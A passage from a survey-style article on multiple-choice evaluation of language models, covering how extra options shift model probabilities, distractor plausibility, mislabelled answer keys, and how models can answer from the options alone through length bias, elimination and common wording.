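| Jev | 64.0 | 23.6 | 12.4 |

Jev's results fit neither theory exactly. The gold answer kept nearly all its probability, which rules out Luce's rule by a wide margin. Elimination by aspects predicts that an option and its exact copy split their share evenly and that the gold answer loses nothing. The paraphrase took only a third of the pair's share, and the gold answer's small loss was statistically significant. This evidence is weaker because a paraphrase written by a language model is not an exact copy and may fit the text a little worse than the original label, although it scored higher than the original on a quarter of the texts.

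### Up to 255 options

The researchers also lengthened the list for 1,000 texts, keeping the correct answer and the competing label in the first two places. They added either labels from the same test or unrelated ones, such as emotions and encyclopedia categories.

| | K = 4 | K = 16 | K = 64 | K = 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical shift, unrelated padding (nats) | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 1.02 |
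| Typical shift, same-test padding (nats) | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Average shift towards gold, unrelated padding (nats) | +0.06 | −0.04 | −0.24 | −0.31 |
| Accuracy, unrelated padding (%) | 85.2 | 85.2 | 84.0 | 81.4 |
| Accuracy, same-test padding (%) | 85.5 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 83.9 |

Each doubling of the unrelated padding added about 0.14 nats to the typical shift up to 128 options, and the last doubling added 0.06. Unrelated options caused larger shifts than related ones, although they are easier to rule out. The difference between the two at K = 255 is probably larger than the table shows, because there were too few related labels from the same test (BANKING77 has only 77) and the researchers filled the rest of those lists with unrelated ones.

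How much an added option shifts the odds depends on how the model scores the list. In Kev-4B, an open model that scores each option separately, one added option moved the odds by only 0.01 to 0.03 nats. In Qwen3.5-4B-Base, an open model whose prompt contained the whole list, the odds moved by 0.70 to 1.10 nats, more than twice as much as in Jev. Although Kev's odds were stable, its accuracy fell more than Jev's on long lists. On the texts where the top two options were close, Kev's accuracy fell from 74.7% with two options to 57.8% with 255, while Jev's fell from 72.9% to 62.7%.

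Options affect the choice only within their own question. When Jev answered up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions in the same call, its average probability for the gold answer changed by less than 0.0006.

### Why Laya's odds moved towards the right answer

Khan and colleagues found that the added options instead helped the gold answer in Laya. Its raw-score lead over a fixed competing option grew by 0.24 to 0.54 nats per doubling of K in the released model and by 0.80 to 2.07 in the version they trained further. The further-trained version divides its scores by 5 before converting them to probabilities, so its reported log-odds rose by about 0.16 to 0.41 nats per doubling.

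The choice of rival probably explains part of the difference from Jev. In Laya, Khan and colleagues drew the rival at random, so it was usually weak and the gold answer already had a large lead. Jev used the strongest wrong answer as the rival, on texts where the model was undecided. A single unrelated or random option helped the gold answer in Jev only when that answer was already ahead. If extra options tend to widen an existing lead, the effect would be much easier to see in Laya.

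The added options also differed. Khan and colleagues added other support-ticket and HR labels, some of which must have resembled the rival and could have taken probability from it, though they can't confirm this because they did not control for similarity. Jev's unrelated padding had nothing similar to the rival. That would explain why the padding didn't help the gold answer, but not why it hurt that answer.

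The harm appeared mainly on lists longer than those Khan and colleagues used for this test, which had at most 12 options. Up to K = 16, Jev's average shift stayed within 0.06 nats of zero. A long list of unrelated labels may make Jev less certain, which would pull the odds towards even and so, on average, away from the gold answer. But lower certainty alone wouldn't change which of the two answers is ahead, and accuracy fell by 4 points, so in some texts a wrong answer must have overtaken the right one. Testing both kinds of padding with both kinds of rival on the same model would distinguish between these explanations, but neither team did this.

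### What a reported probability means

Adding a third option hardly changed Jev's accuracy, which was 85.5% with two options and between 85.3% and 86.1% with three, depending on the kind of option added. But on BANKING77, Jev's top choice changed on 5–6% of texts after the researchers added an ordinary third option and on 15% after they added a paraphrase of an existing option, compared with 1% between identical calls. The changes that corrected errors largely cancelled out those that caused them, and a switch from a wrong answer to its paraphrase doesn't affect accuracy.

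The shifts matter more for software that acts on the probability itself, for example by sending a request to a person whenever the model is less than 70% sure. A shift of 0.3 nats turns a probability of 0.70 into 0.63 or 0.76, and a shift of 1 nat turns it into 0.46 or 0.86. A threshold that works for one list may be wrong for another, even if the model is equally accurate on both. Asking a separate yes/no question about each option makes the scores comparable across lists but lowers accuracy somewhat.

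Some of the dependence can come from the software around the model. The released version of Laya divides its scores by 1.91 when there are two options but by 1.00 when there are six to ten. With the support-ticket labels and two options, the gold answer led its rival by an average of 5.3 nats in raw scores, which gives reported odds of about 16 to 1. With ten options, the same raw lead would give reported odds of about 200 to 1.

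Khan and colleagues also tested whether pairwise comparisons predict the answer to a longer question. They asked Laya to choose between the gold answer and each rival separately, and predicted a correct answer to the longer question only if the gold answer won every time. For the longest lists, with 12 or 24 options, this method predicted accuracy to within 4.7 points in all six combinations of model and label pool. Combining the pairwise odds into a probability for the gold answer missed the reported figure by 9 to 23 points on average.

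## How the plausibility of wrong options changes results

Two questions with the same wording, correct answer and number of options can still differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose a question asks which energy source is renewable, and the correct answer is "Solar". If the other options are "Coal", "Oil" and "Natural gas", a model has to know what "renewable" means. If they are "Lisbon", "Lima" and "Oslo", it only has to notice which option relates to energy. A random guess is right a quarter of the time in both cases. Replacing the wrong options while keeping their number fixed therefore measures competition between options separately from lucky guessing.

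### Working distractors in tests for people

*Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (Song and Park, 2026) describes a common rule of thumb in educational testing, under which a distractor works if about 5% of test-takers or more pick it. The rule exempts questions that over 90% of people answer correctly. If 92% are right, the distractors share the remaining 8%, so at most one can reach 5%. Distractor strength avoids this problem because it measures a distractor's share of the wrong responses only. If 6% of all test-takers choose "Natural gas" and the other 2% who are wrong choose "Coal", "Natural gas" has a strength of 6/8, or 0.75.

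Wrong options that almost nobody picks add little to a test and can make a question worse, according to research reviewed in *Structure-Aware Modeling of Multiple-Choice Questions Improves Automatic Difficulty Estimation* (2026). They are also common. Thomas Haladyna and Steven Downing reported in 1993 that test questions seldom had more than three useful options, including the correct one. Michael Rodriguez's 2005 review of 80 years of studies concluded that three options are usually enough.

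Testing guidelines also require distractors to be wrong, give no clues to the answer and not be too easy to rule out (summarised in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, 2025). These requirements conflict because the closer a distractor is to the truth, the more likely it is that an expert could defend it as correct.

Weak distractors also distort the correction for chance. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and, on the rest, guesses between the correct answer and one plausible distractor out of four options. It scores 80%, which gives a chance-normalised accuracy of 0.73 instead of 0.60. Adding six options that the model always rejects leaves its score at 80% but raises the normalised figure to 0.78, because the formula assumes that a guessing model is equally likely to pick any of the ten options.

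### Measuring competition from a model's probabilities

Testers need many people's answers to apply the 5% rule, but letter scoring gives a probability for every option in a single run. Song and Park reduce these probabilities to two numbers per question. One is the probability of the model's top choice. The other, normalised residual entropy, measures how evenly the model spreads the remaining probability. To calculate it, they remove the top choice, rescale the other probabilities so that they add up to 1, and compute

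$$H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i}{\log_2 (K-1)}$$

where the sum covers the options that remain. The result is 1 if they are equally probable and 0 if one of them has all the remaining probability. For example, if a model gives "Solar" 70%, "Natural gas" 24% and the other two 3% each, the rescaled figures are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.58.

Each question becomes a point with these two numbers as coordinates, and Song and Park call the set of points for a whole test a probability landscape. They summarise it by the average distance between pairs of points. This distance is small when the model treats most questions alike, and large when it is confident on some and undecided on others. For three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the distance was 0.40 on ARC, a set of school science questions, and 0.48 on MMLU.

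These measures describe a test but don't show how good its distractors are. Rescaling discards how much probability the distractors received in total, so three distractors with 0.1% each get the same maximum entropy as three with 20% each. This may be why ARC had the highest average entropy of the four tests even though the models found it easiest. The entropies of individual questions also hardly correlated between models. The average distance varied by model too. On ARC, it was 0.37 for Qwen 2.5 7B, 0.07 for the 32B version and 0.34 for the 72B version. Song and Park therefore use the measures to compare whole tests, not to pick out bad questions.

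### What a wrong answer reveals about a model

Right-or-wrong scoring treats "Natural gas" and "Coal" as the same mistake. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, instead fitted a curve for every option, using a method that the psychometrician R. Darrell Bock published in 1972. If θ is a model's ability, the probability that it chooses option i is

$$P_i(\theta) = \frac{e^{a_i\theta + c_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j\theta + c_j}}$$

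Here c is the option's basic appeal and a is how fast that appeal grows with ability. To see why the choice of wrong answer matters, consider an invented example where a is 1.5 for "Solar", 0.3 for "Natural gas" and −0.9 for "Coal" and "Oil", while c is 0.5 for "Solar" and "Natural gas" and −0.5 for "Coal" and "Oil".

| Probability (%) | Solar | Natural gas | Coal | Oil | Natural gas as a share of errors |
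|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, θ = −1 | 8 | 27 | 33 | 33 | 29 |
| Average model, θ = 0 | 37 | 37 | 13 | 13 | 58 |
| Strong model, θ = 1 | 73 | 22 | 2 | 2 | 82 |

A model that answers "Natural gas" is wrong but probably stronger than one that answers "Coal".

Fisher information measures how precisely a response can determine a model's ability. It is the sum of two parts, one from whether the answer was right and one from which wrong answer the model chose. For the average model in the example, the second part adds 33% to the first. When Fei and colleagues fitted their version to 189 models and 31,554 questions from 14 tests, the second part added 101% on average. At that rate, a test scored by which option the model chose would need only about half as many questions as one scored right or wrong to reach the same precision.

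Wrong answers add little to a ranking of models when the test has tens of thousands of questions. Fei and colleagues ranked models using the wrong answers alone, and the result had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the ranking from all the information (1 is perfect agreement). Right-or-wrong scores alone did better, at 0.98. Wrong answers matter more in short tests. The 41 most informative questions were enough to reproduce the full ranking fairly well (Kendall's τ, a stricter rank correlation, was 0.85).

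Bock's original formula also fitted language models poorly. Its ranking agreed less well than plain accuracy did with human preferences on the Arena leaderboard, where people compare models' replies. Fei and colleagues then added terms for each model's position bias, general confidence and habits when a question is too hard for it, and the new version agreed better than plain accuracy, 0.92 to 0.87. Both versions assume that, apart from these habits, a model's preferences follow Luce's rule. They can describe a fixed list of options well, but the odds shifts in Jev are a reason not to trust them to predict what happens when the list changes.

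Fei and colleagues use the fitted curves as an alternative to the 5% rule, calling a distractor informative if it is the most likely response at some level of ability. Many recent tests have more than one such distractor per question, and newer tests tend to have more than older ones.

### The same question with different distractors

Song and Park replaced every distractor with a city name in 1,000 questions from each of four tests, keeping four options per question. They then averaged the accuracy of the same three small models.

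| Accuracy (%) | Original distractors | City names |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 91.4 | 99.7 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 83.4 | 99.1 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a scene) | 73.3 | 98.5 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 60.2 | 98.6 |

Under the know-or-guess formula, the models would know 47% of the MMLU answers with the original distractors and 98% when city names replace them. The models and questions were the same in both cases, so the formula's k depends on the wrong options as well as on what a model knows. The 98.6% accuracy with city names is no better as an estimate of knowledge, because a model can find the answer by looking for the option that isn't a city.

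Real answers borrowed from other questions are a middle case between city names and carefully written distractors. In *From Understanding to Generation*, Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025) give an example from the trivia test TriviaQA, a question about which European country was the first to abolish capital punishment. The correct answer is Norway. Distractors drawn at random from other questions were "Chicago Bears", "Ballet" and "6", while a language model asked for plausible distractors wrote "Germany", "Italy" and "Poland".

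Hangya and colleagues wanted an efficient substitute for tests in which models write out their answers. They tracked eight open models through training and checked how closely multiple-choice scores followed written-answer scores. Plausible distractors did not clearly bring the two closer than random ones did. On TriviaQA, the correlation within each model averaged 0.87 with plausible distractors and 0.86 with random ones. Random distractors gave higher correlations for models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and plausible ones gave slightly higher correlations for models of about 7 billion. Hangya and colleagues suggest that weak models produce answers unrelated to the question while stronger ones make near misses, so each group needs distractors that match its errors. This is only a conjecture because the study covered so few models.

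Random distractors stop separating models once every model can reject them. In one arithmetic test, even the plausible distractors seemed too easy. Multiple-choice scores rose early in training and then levelled off, while the models' written answers improved sharply only later. Options borrowed from other questions are harder to reject when those questions are closely related, as in Eltahir and colleagues' pooling experiment. Lee and Son's lists of a hundred options were also harder with mixed distractors than with easy ones.

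### Distractors written by models

In *D-GEN*, Byun and Choi (2025) trained a Llama model on about 100,000 existing questions to write wrong options, then used it to replace all three distractors in every MMLU question. They tested 21 open models on both versions. Accuracy fell by 5 points on average with the new distractors. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct dropped from 78.9% to 72.0%, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 68.1% to 62.0%. The average drop was about the same as the one Guo, Yan and colleagues found for the 17 medical models when they added a fifth option to MedQA questions, although *D-GEN* kept the number of options at four. The models' ranking barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.99).

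Models seem especially likely to choose wrong options that were written by a model. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* tested 17 models on 896 questions about nonverbal social behaviour in early childhood. Each question had one wrong option written by an expert and two written by the model Qwen3-VL-32B.

In *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), the expert's distractor drew 22.1% of errors, compared with the third it would have drawn if errors had spread evenly. The two model-written distractors therefore drew about 39% each on average. Qwen models did not avoid the distractors written by another Qwen model, since the expert's distractor drew 21.0% of their errors.

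*Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past. Its question designers marked the distractors they expected to be strongest, most of which a language model had written. Under probability scoring, the marked distractors beat the correct answer about two-thirds of the time, so people can evidently recognise a strong distractor even when a model wrote it.

Human judges do not always see a difference between human-written and model-written distractors. In *From Model to Classroom* (2025), experts rated the plausibility of distractors in Portuguese school questions. Human-written ones averaged 3.93 and those by the model Gemma-2 averaged 3.61, but the differences between sources were not statistically significant. A distractor that misleads a language model may not mislead a person, so human ratings cannot replace testing on models.

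Different models also tend to write similar distractors. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) had five models write new distractors for university exams in biopsychology and immunopharmacology and for SciQ, a public set of science questions. The models' distractors overlapped considerably but generally differed from the human ones. Those from the three Qwen models were the most alike. Similar distractors tend to cause errors on the same questions, so adding them may lower accuracy less than adding dissimilar ones.

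Who writes the distractors can also change which clues the options contain. On SciQ, where chance is 25%, always choosing the option most prevalent in Wikipedia was right 34% of the time with human-written distractors, 39% with distractors written by Qwen3-80B and 19% with those written by GPT-OSS-120B.

### When an added option is also right

A distractor can cause many errors because it is plausible or because it is actually correct. Byun and Choi's program removed duplicates and copies of the gold answer but did not check that the new options were wrong, so some of the 5-point loss may come from right answers marked as errors. When the gold answer was "all of these", their model sometimes wrote false options, which made the gold answer false as well. They also compared how uncertain three larger models were with the old and new distractors and found little difference. That test cannot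 show whether the new distractors were wrong, because a second correct answer also makes a model uncertain.

In a separate check, people rated how clearly wrong the distractors were in seven other kinds of task. Mathematics scored 5.00 out of 5, but commonsense reasoning scored only 3.76, mostly because of questions about causes and effects. If a student forgets her homework, for instance, several consequences are plausible. Byun and Choi had tried GPT-4o as a judge but found it unreliable, since it sometimes marked distractors down for being wrong even though they were meant to be wrong.

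Irrelevant options are particularly risky in questions containing "not" or "except", because they can be correct answers. For example, "Lisbon" is a correct answer to a question asking which option is not a renewable energy source. In Song and Park's experiment, the models still missed 30 questions when the wrong options were city names. Of these, 15 contained "not" or "except", another six were about places, so a city was a plausible answer, and three had a wrong answer key.

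*Turkish MMLU Pro* (Bayram, 2026) took Turkish exam questions with five options and added five more from other questions in the same subject. The model used to select the added options had to pick five even when no candidate was suitable. On 981 questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 93.7% with five options and 83.1% with ten. The know-or-guess formula, which assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, predicts a loss of less than one point. Of the 115 answers that changed from right to wrong, 102 changed to an added option.

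Bayram's figures suggest that faulty questions explain more of the loss in accuracy than ordinary competition from wrong options does. Accuracy fell by 24.4 points on questions that a simple rule flagged as negative, and by 5.9 points on the others. In an audit of 200 questions, one set of records listed 47 with more than one correct answer and another listed 31, though 25 of those 31 remained unresolved. If 16–24% of the questions have a second right answer, and a model picks the one missing from the key on half of them, even a model that knew everything would lose 8 to 12 points, about as much as GPT-6 Astra did. The test also changed the order and labels of the options, so some of the loss may come from those changes rather than from the options' content.

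MMLU-Pro has similar errors, although experts reviewed it. *BenchMarker* (2026) applied an automatic checker for writing flaws to MMLU and MMLU-Pro. The share of questions flagged for implausible distractors rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, and the share flagged for a "wrong" option that is in fact correct rose from 10% to 22%. Many of the added options were therefore either too implausible to matter or correct.

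Some MMLU-Pro options marked wrong are actually correct, which affects experiments that shorten its option lists, such as the one by Guo, Ge and colleagues. They deleted wrong options at random, so a second correct answer remained in all the ten-option versions but in only a third of the four-option ones. If 22% of the ten-option questions have a second correct answer, about 7% of the four-option questions would too. A model that knows about 60% of the answers and chooses at random between two correct options would then lose about 4 points more because of this with ten options than with four. These mislabelled options could therefore explain more than half of the accuracy loss that seemed to come from competition among options in Llama-3.1-8B's results.

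The estimate that 22% of the questions have a second right answer is probably too high. If it were correct, even a perfect model that chose at random between the two right answers would average only about 89%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 89.8%. Either the checker flags too many questions or models usually choose the official answer when two are defensible.

Mistakes in the original answer key distort comparisons between short and long option lists less than mistakes in the added options do. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports an audit of 612 medical questions, most of them chosen because leading models disagreed or all twelve models had missed them. Claude Opus 5.5 judged each key without seeing the models' answers, and a second reviewer tried to defend every key it had flagged. The audit upheld 125 of the 136 flags. Removing those questions raised every model's accuracy by 2 to 3 points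 and hardly changed their ranking. A wrong key is present at every list length, so its effect partly cancels out in the comparison. A second right answer among the added options is present only in the longer list, so all the accuracy lost to it looks like an effect of list length.

An added option that is also correct lowers the scores of strong models more than those of weak ones. A model that guesses was unlikely to be right anyway, but a model that knows the subject may recognise the added option as correct and lose a point for choosing it. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) uses this pattern to find faulty questions. As models improve, they choose a good distractor less often, but they choose a correct option that is labelled wrong more often. For each question, the paper compares a curve in which the strongest models always match the answer key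 with one in which they never do, and flags the question if the second fits better.

Land and Bikel ran their method for flagging suspicious questions on 114 models and seven benchmarks. According to their reference labels, 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had a wrong answer key. GPT-5.4 produced those labels by weighing the judgements of several strong models, so the check is partly circular. If strong models share a misconception, both the flag and the label will be wrong. Land and Bikel also found that errors from MMLU-Pro reappear in later tests built from its questions.

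Human checks are also imperfect. In *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), two experts judged whether 150 model-written questions on UK public health guidance were valid. They agreed on 81%, but their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.39. *SuperGPQA* (2025) reports that crowd workers were poor judges of generated distractors, and that leading models of 2024 struggled to write suitable ones for questions asking which statement is correct. In *SciCustom* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three master's students checked 50 chemistry questions to which a model had added distractors and rated 92% of them valid. An error rate of 8% is larger than many of the differences between short and long option lists that researchers try to measure.

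## How models answer from the options alone

When every wrong option is a city name, as in Song and Park's experiment, a model can pick the right answer without seeing the question. Few published questions are that bad, but many have a milder version of the same weakness. Researchers measure it by showing the model only the options and checking how far its accuracy exceeds chance. Accuracy above chance means the model could get some answers right without using the question, so its ordinary score is weaker evidence of knowledge than it looks.

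### Accuracy with the question hidden

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, ran this test with four open models on three four-option benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models did better than always choosing the most common answer letter. Llama 2 70B did best, with 58.5% on HellaSwag, where always choosing that letter gets about 25%. HellaSwag is the only one of the three in which people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so the models may have recognized the right answer by its style.

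Later models also score well above chance from the options alone. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC without seeing the questions. Step-by-step reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and test when the models saw the question, but in only 15 when they didn't.

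In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on questions it had not seen in training. Unlike the models above, it had an opportunity to learn the habits of a particular test's writers. The last column corrects their figures for chance.

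| Test | Blind guess (%) | Qwen3-4B, options only (%) | Chance-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 0.19 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 | 0.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 0.34 |
| MMMU-Pro, without its images | 10 | 51 | 0.46 |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50 | 83 | 0.66 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 | 0.83 |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 | 0.91 |

MMLU-Pro's ten options reveal more about the right answer than MMLU's four, probably because GPT-4-Turbo wrote most of the extra ones and left recognisable traces. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, and the cleaning made the right answers easier to spot. The table shows how much a classifier can learn from the options when trained on them, not how much a chat model uses them in an ordinary test. With a prompt and no training, the same Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro.

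A model's position bias can distort these measurements. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, used 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's exam for judges. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on a subset of them with the question hidden, which looks like a small success. But it answered A 92% of the time, and A was correct in 29% of the subset. Ovcharov therefore subtracts what the habit alone would earn:

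$$\text{excess} = A_{\text{hidden}} - \sum_j q_j\, g_j$$

Here q is the share of the model's answers in position j, and g is the share of right answers in that position. Llama's excess was only 0.5 points. GPT-5.6's was 26.5 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 24.0, GPT-5.4's 10.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's 8.1. The other 14 models that Ovcharov scored this way had an excess of at most 3 points.

Deleting the questions that some models can answer blind, from the options alone, may not stop other models from answering the rest that way. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used this method on WMDP-Bio, a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and removed the 405 questions (32%) that three models all answered correctly blind. Ovcharov filtered questions with one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. He showed it each question's options in eight random orders and dropped the question if Haiku was right five times or more.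 On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku's blind accuracy was 20.4%, below chance, but GPT-5.6's was 51.5%. Replacing the distractors with correct answers from other questions didn't work either. Sonnet 4.6's blind accuracy fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, so far below chance that a test-taker could gain by avoiding whichever option looks best.

### Eliminating options and picking the odd one out

The simplest way to answer without the question is to reject options that are false whatever the question is. In 2025, Balepur and colleagues collected reasoning in which a model rejected an option because spiders don't eat grass and rabbits don't eat mice.

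Recognizing the right answer without the question takes knowledge, which may be why the strongest models did best on the Ukrainian exam. One of its questions asks what a child under 14 may legally do alone. The right answer is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and one distractor replaces "minor" with "various", a wording that isn't in the law. Someone who knows the civil code can tell which phrase is real without seeing the question. Ovcharov ruled out the simpler explanation that right answers quote the law word for word, because a text search of 280,059 pieces of legislation found the right answer only 12.8% of the time.

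Models can eliminate options without the question only if the options mean something by themselves. In LEXam, a set of Swiss law exam questions, the four-option items have answers such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question. With the question hidden, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% on these items.

Some options rule each other out. The original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, has a question about the meaning of the song "Puff the Magic Dragon". Two of its options are that the song is about smoking weed and that it is about smoking marijuana. Both must be wrong, because they mean the same thing and only one option can be right.

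Picking the odd one out takes even less knowledge. An ARC question asks which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that releases heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown only the four objects, correctly chose the car engine because the others belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues changed the right answer to "gas stove", the model wrongly chose the glass bottle as the outlier.

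### Preferring the longest option

Right answers are often longer than wrong ones, perhaps because writers add detail to make them strictly true. In *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (2026), the right answer was initially the single longest option in over 55% of questions, and still in 43.2% after the test's makers lengthened 136 distractors. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that always choosing the longest answer would be right on 42% of WMDP-Bio. On the Ukrainian exam, the same strategy would be right on only 27.8% of questions.

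Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Generalization*, tested whether models prefer long options by changing only the options' length. They told GPT-4o to lengthen the options without hinting at the answer. "Paris", for example, gained a phrase about the city's art, fashion and cuisine. They then used the longer version for either the right option or one wrong option.

| MMLU accuracy (%) | Original | Right option longer | One wrong option longer |
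|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60.3 | 89.0 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5 | 85.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 85.4 | 94.1 | 75.6 |
| GPT-4o | 85.2 | 89.7 | 83.3 |

The smallest model's score varies by 53 points and GPT-4o's by 6, although the questions and the facts in the options stay the same. Some of the gain may come from hints in the longer versions, since GPT-4o had the right answer when it wrote them. But the researchers checked 100 rewritten questions by hand and found a problem in only one, and hints can't explain why a longer wrong option lowers scores.

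Models may be picking the option whose length differs from the others, rather than favoring length itself. When Zhao and colleagues lengthened all three wrong options, models tended to pick the right one, which was now the only short option.

Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, found the opposite with images. Models had to choose the description that fitted a photograph of a bird. GPT-4o scored 71.2% when all four descriptions were long and 62.8% when all were short. It scored 92.8% when only the right one was long and 45.2% when only the right one was short.

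Longer descriptions in this experiment also list more features to check against the photograph, so the fair comparison for a short right answer among long distractors is a list where every description is short. Compared with that list, long distractors lowered GPT-4o's score by 18 points and left Claude Sonnet 4.5's unchanged at 54.5%. Sonnet still did much better, at 80.0%, when only the right description was long. The bias toward long descriptions grew when the researchers blurred the images, which suggests that models rely on length more when they can see less in the image.

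### Following common wording

A model can also favor an option because of how a word or phrase in it appears in ordinary text or in other tests. In FormationEval's first draft, the word "always" appeared 49 times in the options, only in wrong ones, and "may" appeared 13 times, only in correct ones. In WMDP-Bio, "All of the above" is usually correct, and the small model Gemma-2b-it tends to choose it regardless of the other options.

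Text scoring is especially vulnerable to common phrases. Cho and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each HellaSwag question with "Hello, everyone." Under summed text scoring, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave this greeting the top score on 93% of questions, and its accuracy fell by 54 points. Averaging the scores over tokens didn't solve the problem, because a longer greeting, like the opening of a speech, still got the top score on 41% of ARC questions.

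Their remedy is Normalized Probability Shift by the Question (NPSQ), which scores an option by how much the question raises its probability:

$$\text{NPSQ}(x) = \frac{\log P(x \mid Q, C) - \log P(x \mid C)}{-\log P(x \mid C)}$$

Here x is an option, Q is the question and C is whatever the prompt shows of the list. The numerator is how much the question shifts the log-probability of x. The denominator is the largest possible increase, because a log-probability can't rise above 0. Without a question the two probabilities are equal, so every option scores 0, however common its wording.

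Suppose "Solar" has a log-probability of −8 without the question and −4 with it, while "Hello, everyone." has −3 and −3.5. Ordinary text scoring picks the greeting, because −3.5 is higher than −4. NPSQ picks "Solar", because it scores "Solar" at 4/8 = 0.5 and the greeting at −0.5/3 = −0.17. In the experiment, NPSQ picked either greeting less than 0.17% of the time.

NPSQ is less reliable when the prompt lists the options. Suppose a model gives "Solar" a probability of 99% from the options alone and 95% once the question is added, with the remainder split evenly among three distractors each time. "Solar" then gets an NPSQ of −4.1 and each distractor gets 0.28, so the method picks a distractor, although the model gives each one less than 2%. Such cases must be rare, but they arise when NPSQ divides by a number close to zero. NPSQ gave slightly lower accuracy than ordinary scoring when the prompt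 listed the options. Cho and colleagues attribute this to NPSQ removing the help that the options themselves provide.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 67.8% of MMLU questions correctly when scored by letter. In about a fifth of those correct answers, the options contributed more than the question to the winning option's lead over the runner-up. The model was right 60% of the time when the options contributed more, compared with 70% when the question contributed more. Under text scoring, answers to which the options contributed more were right only 32% of the time.

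### Writing flaws in current tests

*BenchMarker* checks up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 tests against 19 rules that educators use for writing multiple-choice items. Educators consider a question unacceptable if it breaks two or more rules, and *BenchMarker* estimates that over 90% of the questions in seven of the tests do. The average HellaSwag question breaks 44% of the rules. Questions from student exams had far fewer flaws than those written by crowd workers or models.

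These counts are rough because they depend on language models as judges. The best single judge agreed with human labels on 82% of cases, but its kappa was only 0.53. Most of the flaws also don't help a guesser. Of the five most common, ambiguous questions, indirectly phrased questions and unclear language make an item harder to answer, while implausible distractors and mismatched grammar between question and option can give the answer away.

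On balance, writing flaws in the questions seem to lower scores. Ten models averaged 75% on questions with two or more flaws and 83% on the rest. Removing the flawed questions also changed the ranking, moving Gemini 2.5 Pro from third to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth.

### Can answering from the options be real inference?

A model that answers without seeing the question may be inferring what the question was. If the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model could choose the soda can because it is the only drink. It could also reason that the other three are hard to recycle, guess that the question is about recycling, and choose the soda can on that basis. The second method uses much of the knowledge that the question tests.

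Balepur and colleagues found signs of the second route in 2025. When a model guessed the missing question in its reasoning and answered correctly, its guess matched the original 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it answered incorrectly, its guess matched only 9% and 13% of the time. *BenchMarker* uses the same idea to separate shortcuts from inference, counting a question as having a shortcut only if models answer it from the options alone and then fail to reconstruct it. This test cut the share of TruthfulQA questions counted as flawed from 83% to 6%.

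Some of that match arises because the model picks an answer before it guesses the question. A model that picked the soda can for a bad reason will still look for a question that "soda can" answers, so it is more likely to find the original than a model that picked motor oil. The 6% is therefore probably too low. In a 2024 study, Balepur and colleagues had Llama 2 write the question first and then answer it. Among 43 ARC cases in which it reached the right answer and had written a question that one of the options answered, 42% of the questions matched the original. That figure may also be lower because Llama 2 is a weaker model.

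Memorization is a third possible explanation, because *BenchMarker* found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online. Ovcharov tested for it by hiding one distractor and asking models to reproduce it, which nobody could do from legal knowledge alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases, so it had probably seen some of the exam. But when shown only the options, it did no better on those questions than on the others.

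TruthfulQA's creators argue in *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA* (2025) that models mostly don't use such clues when they can see the question. Nearly all models scored higher on a new two-option version than on the original, although the original's five or six options offered more clues. This is weak evidence, since guesses are also more likely to be right with two options.

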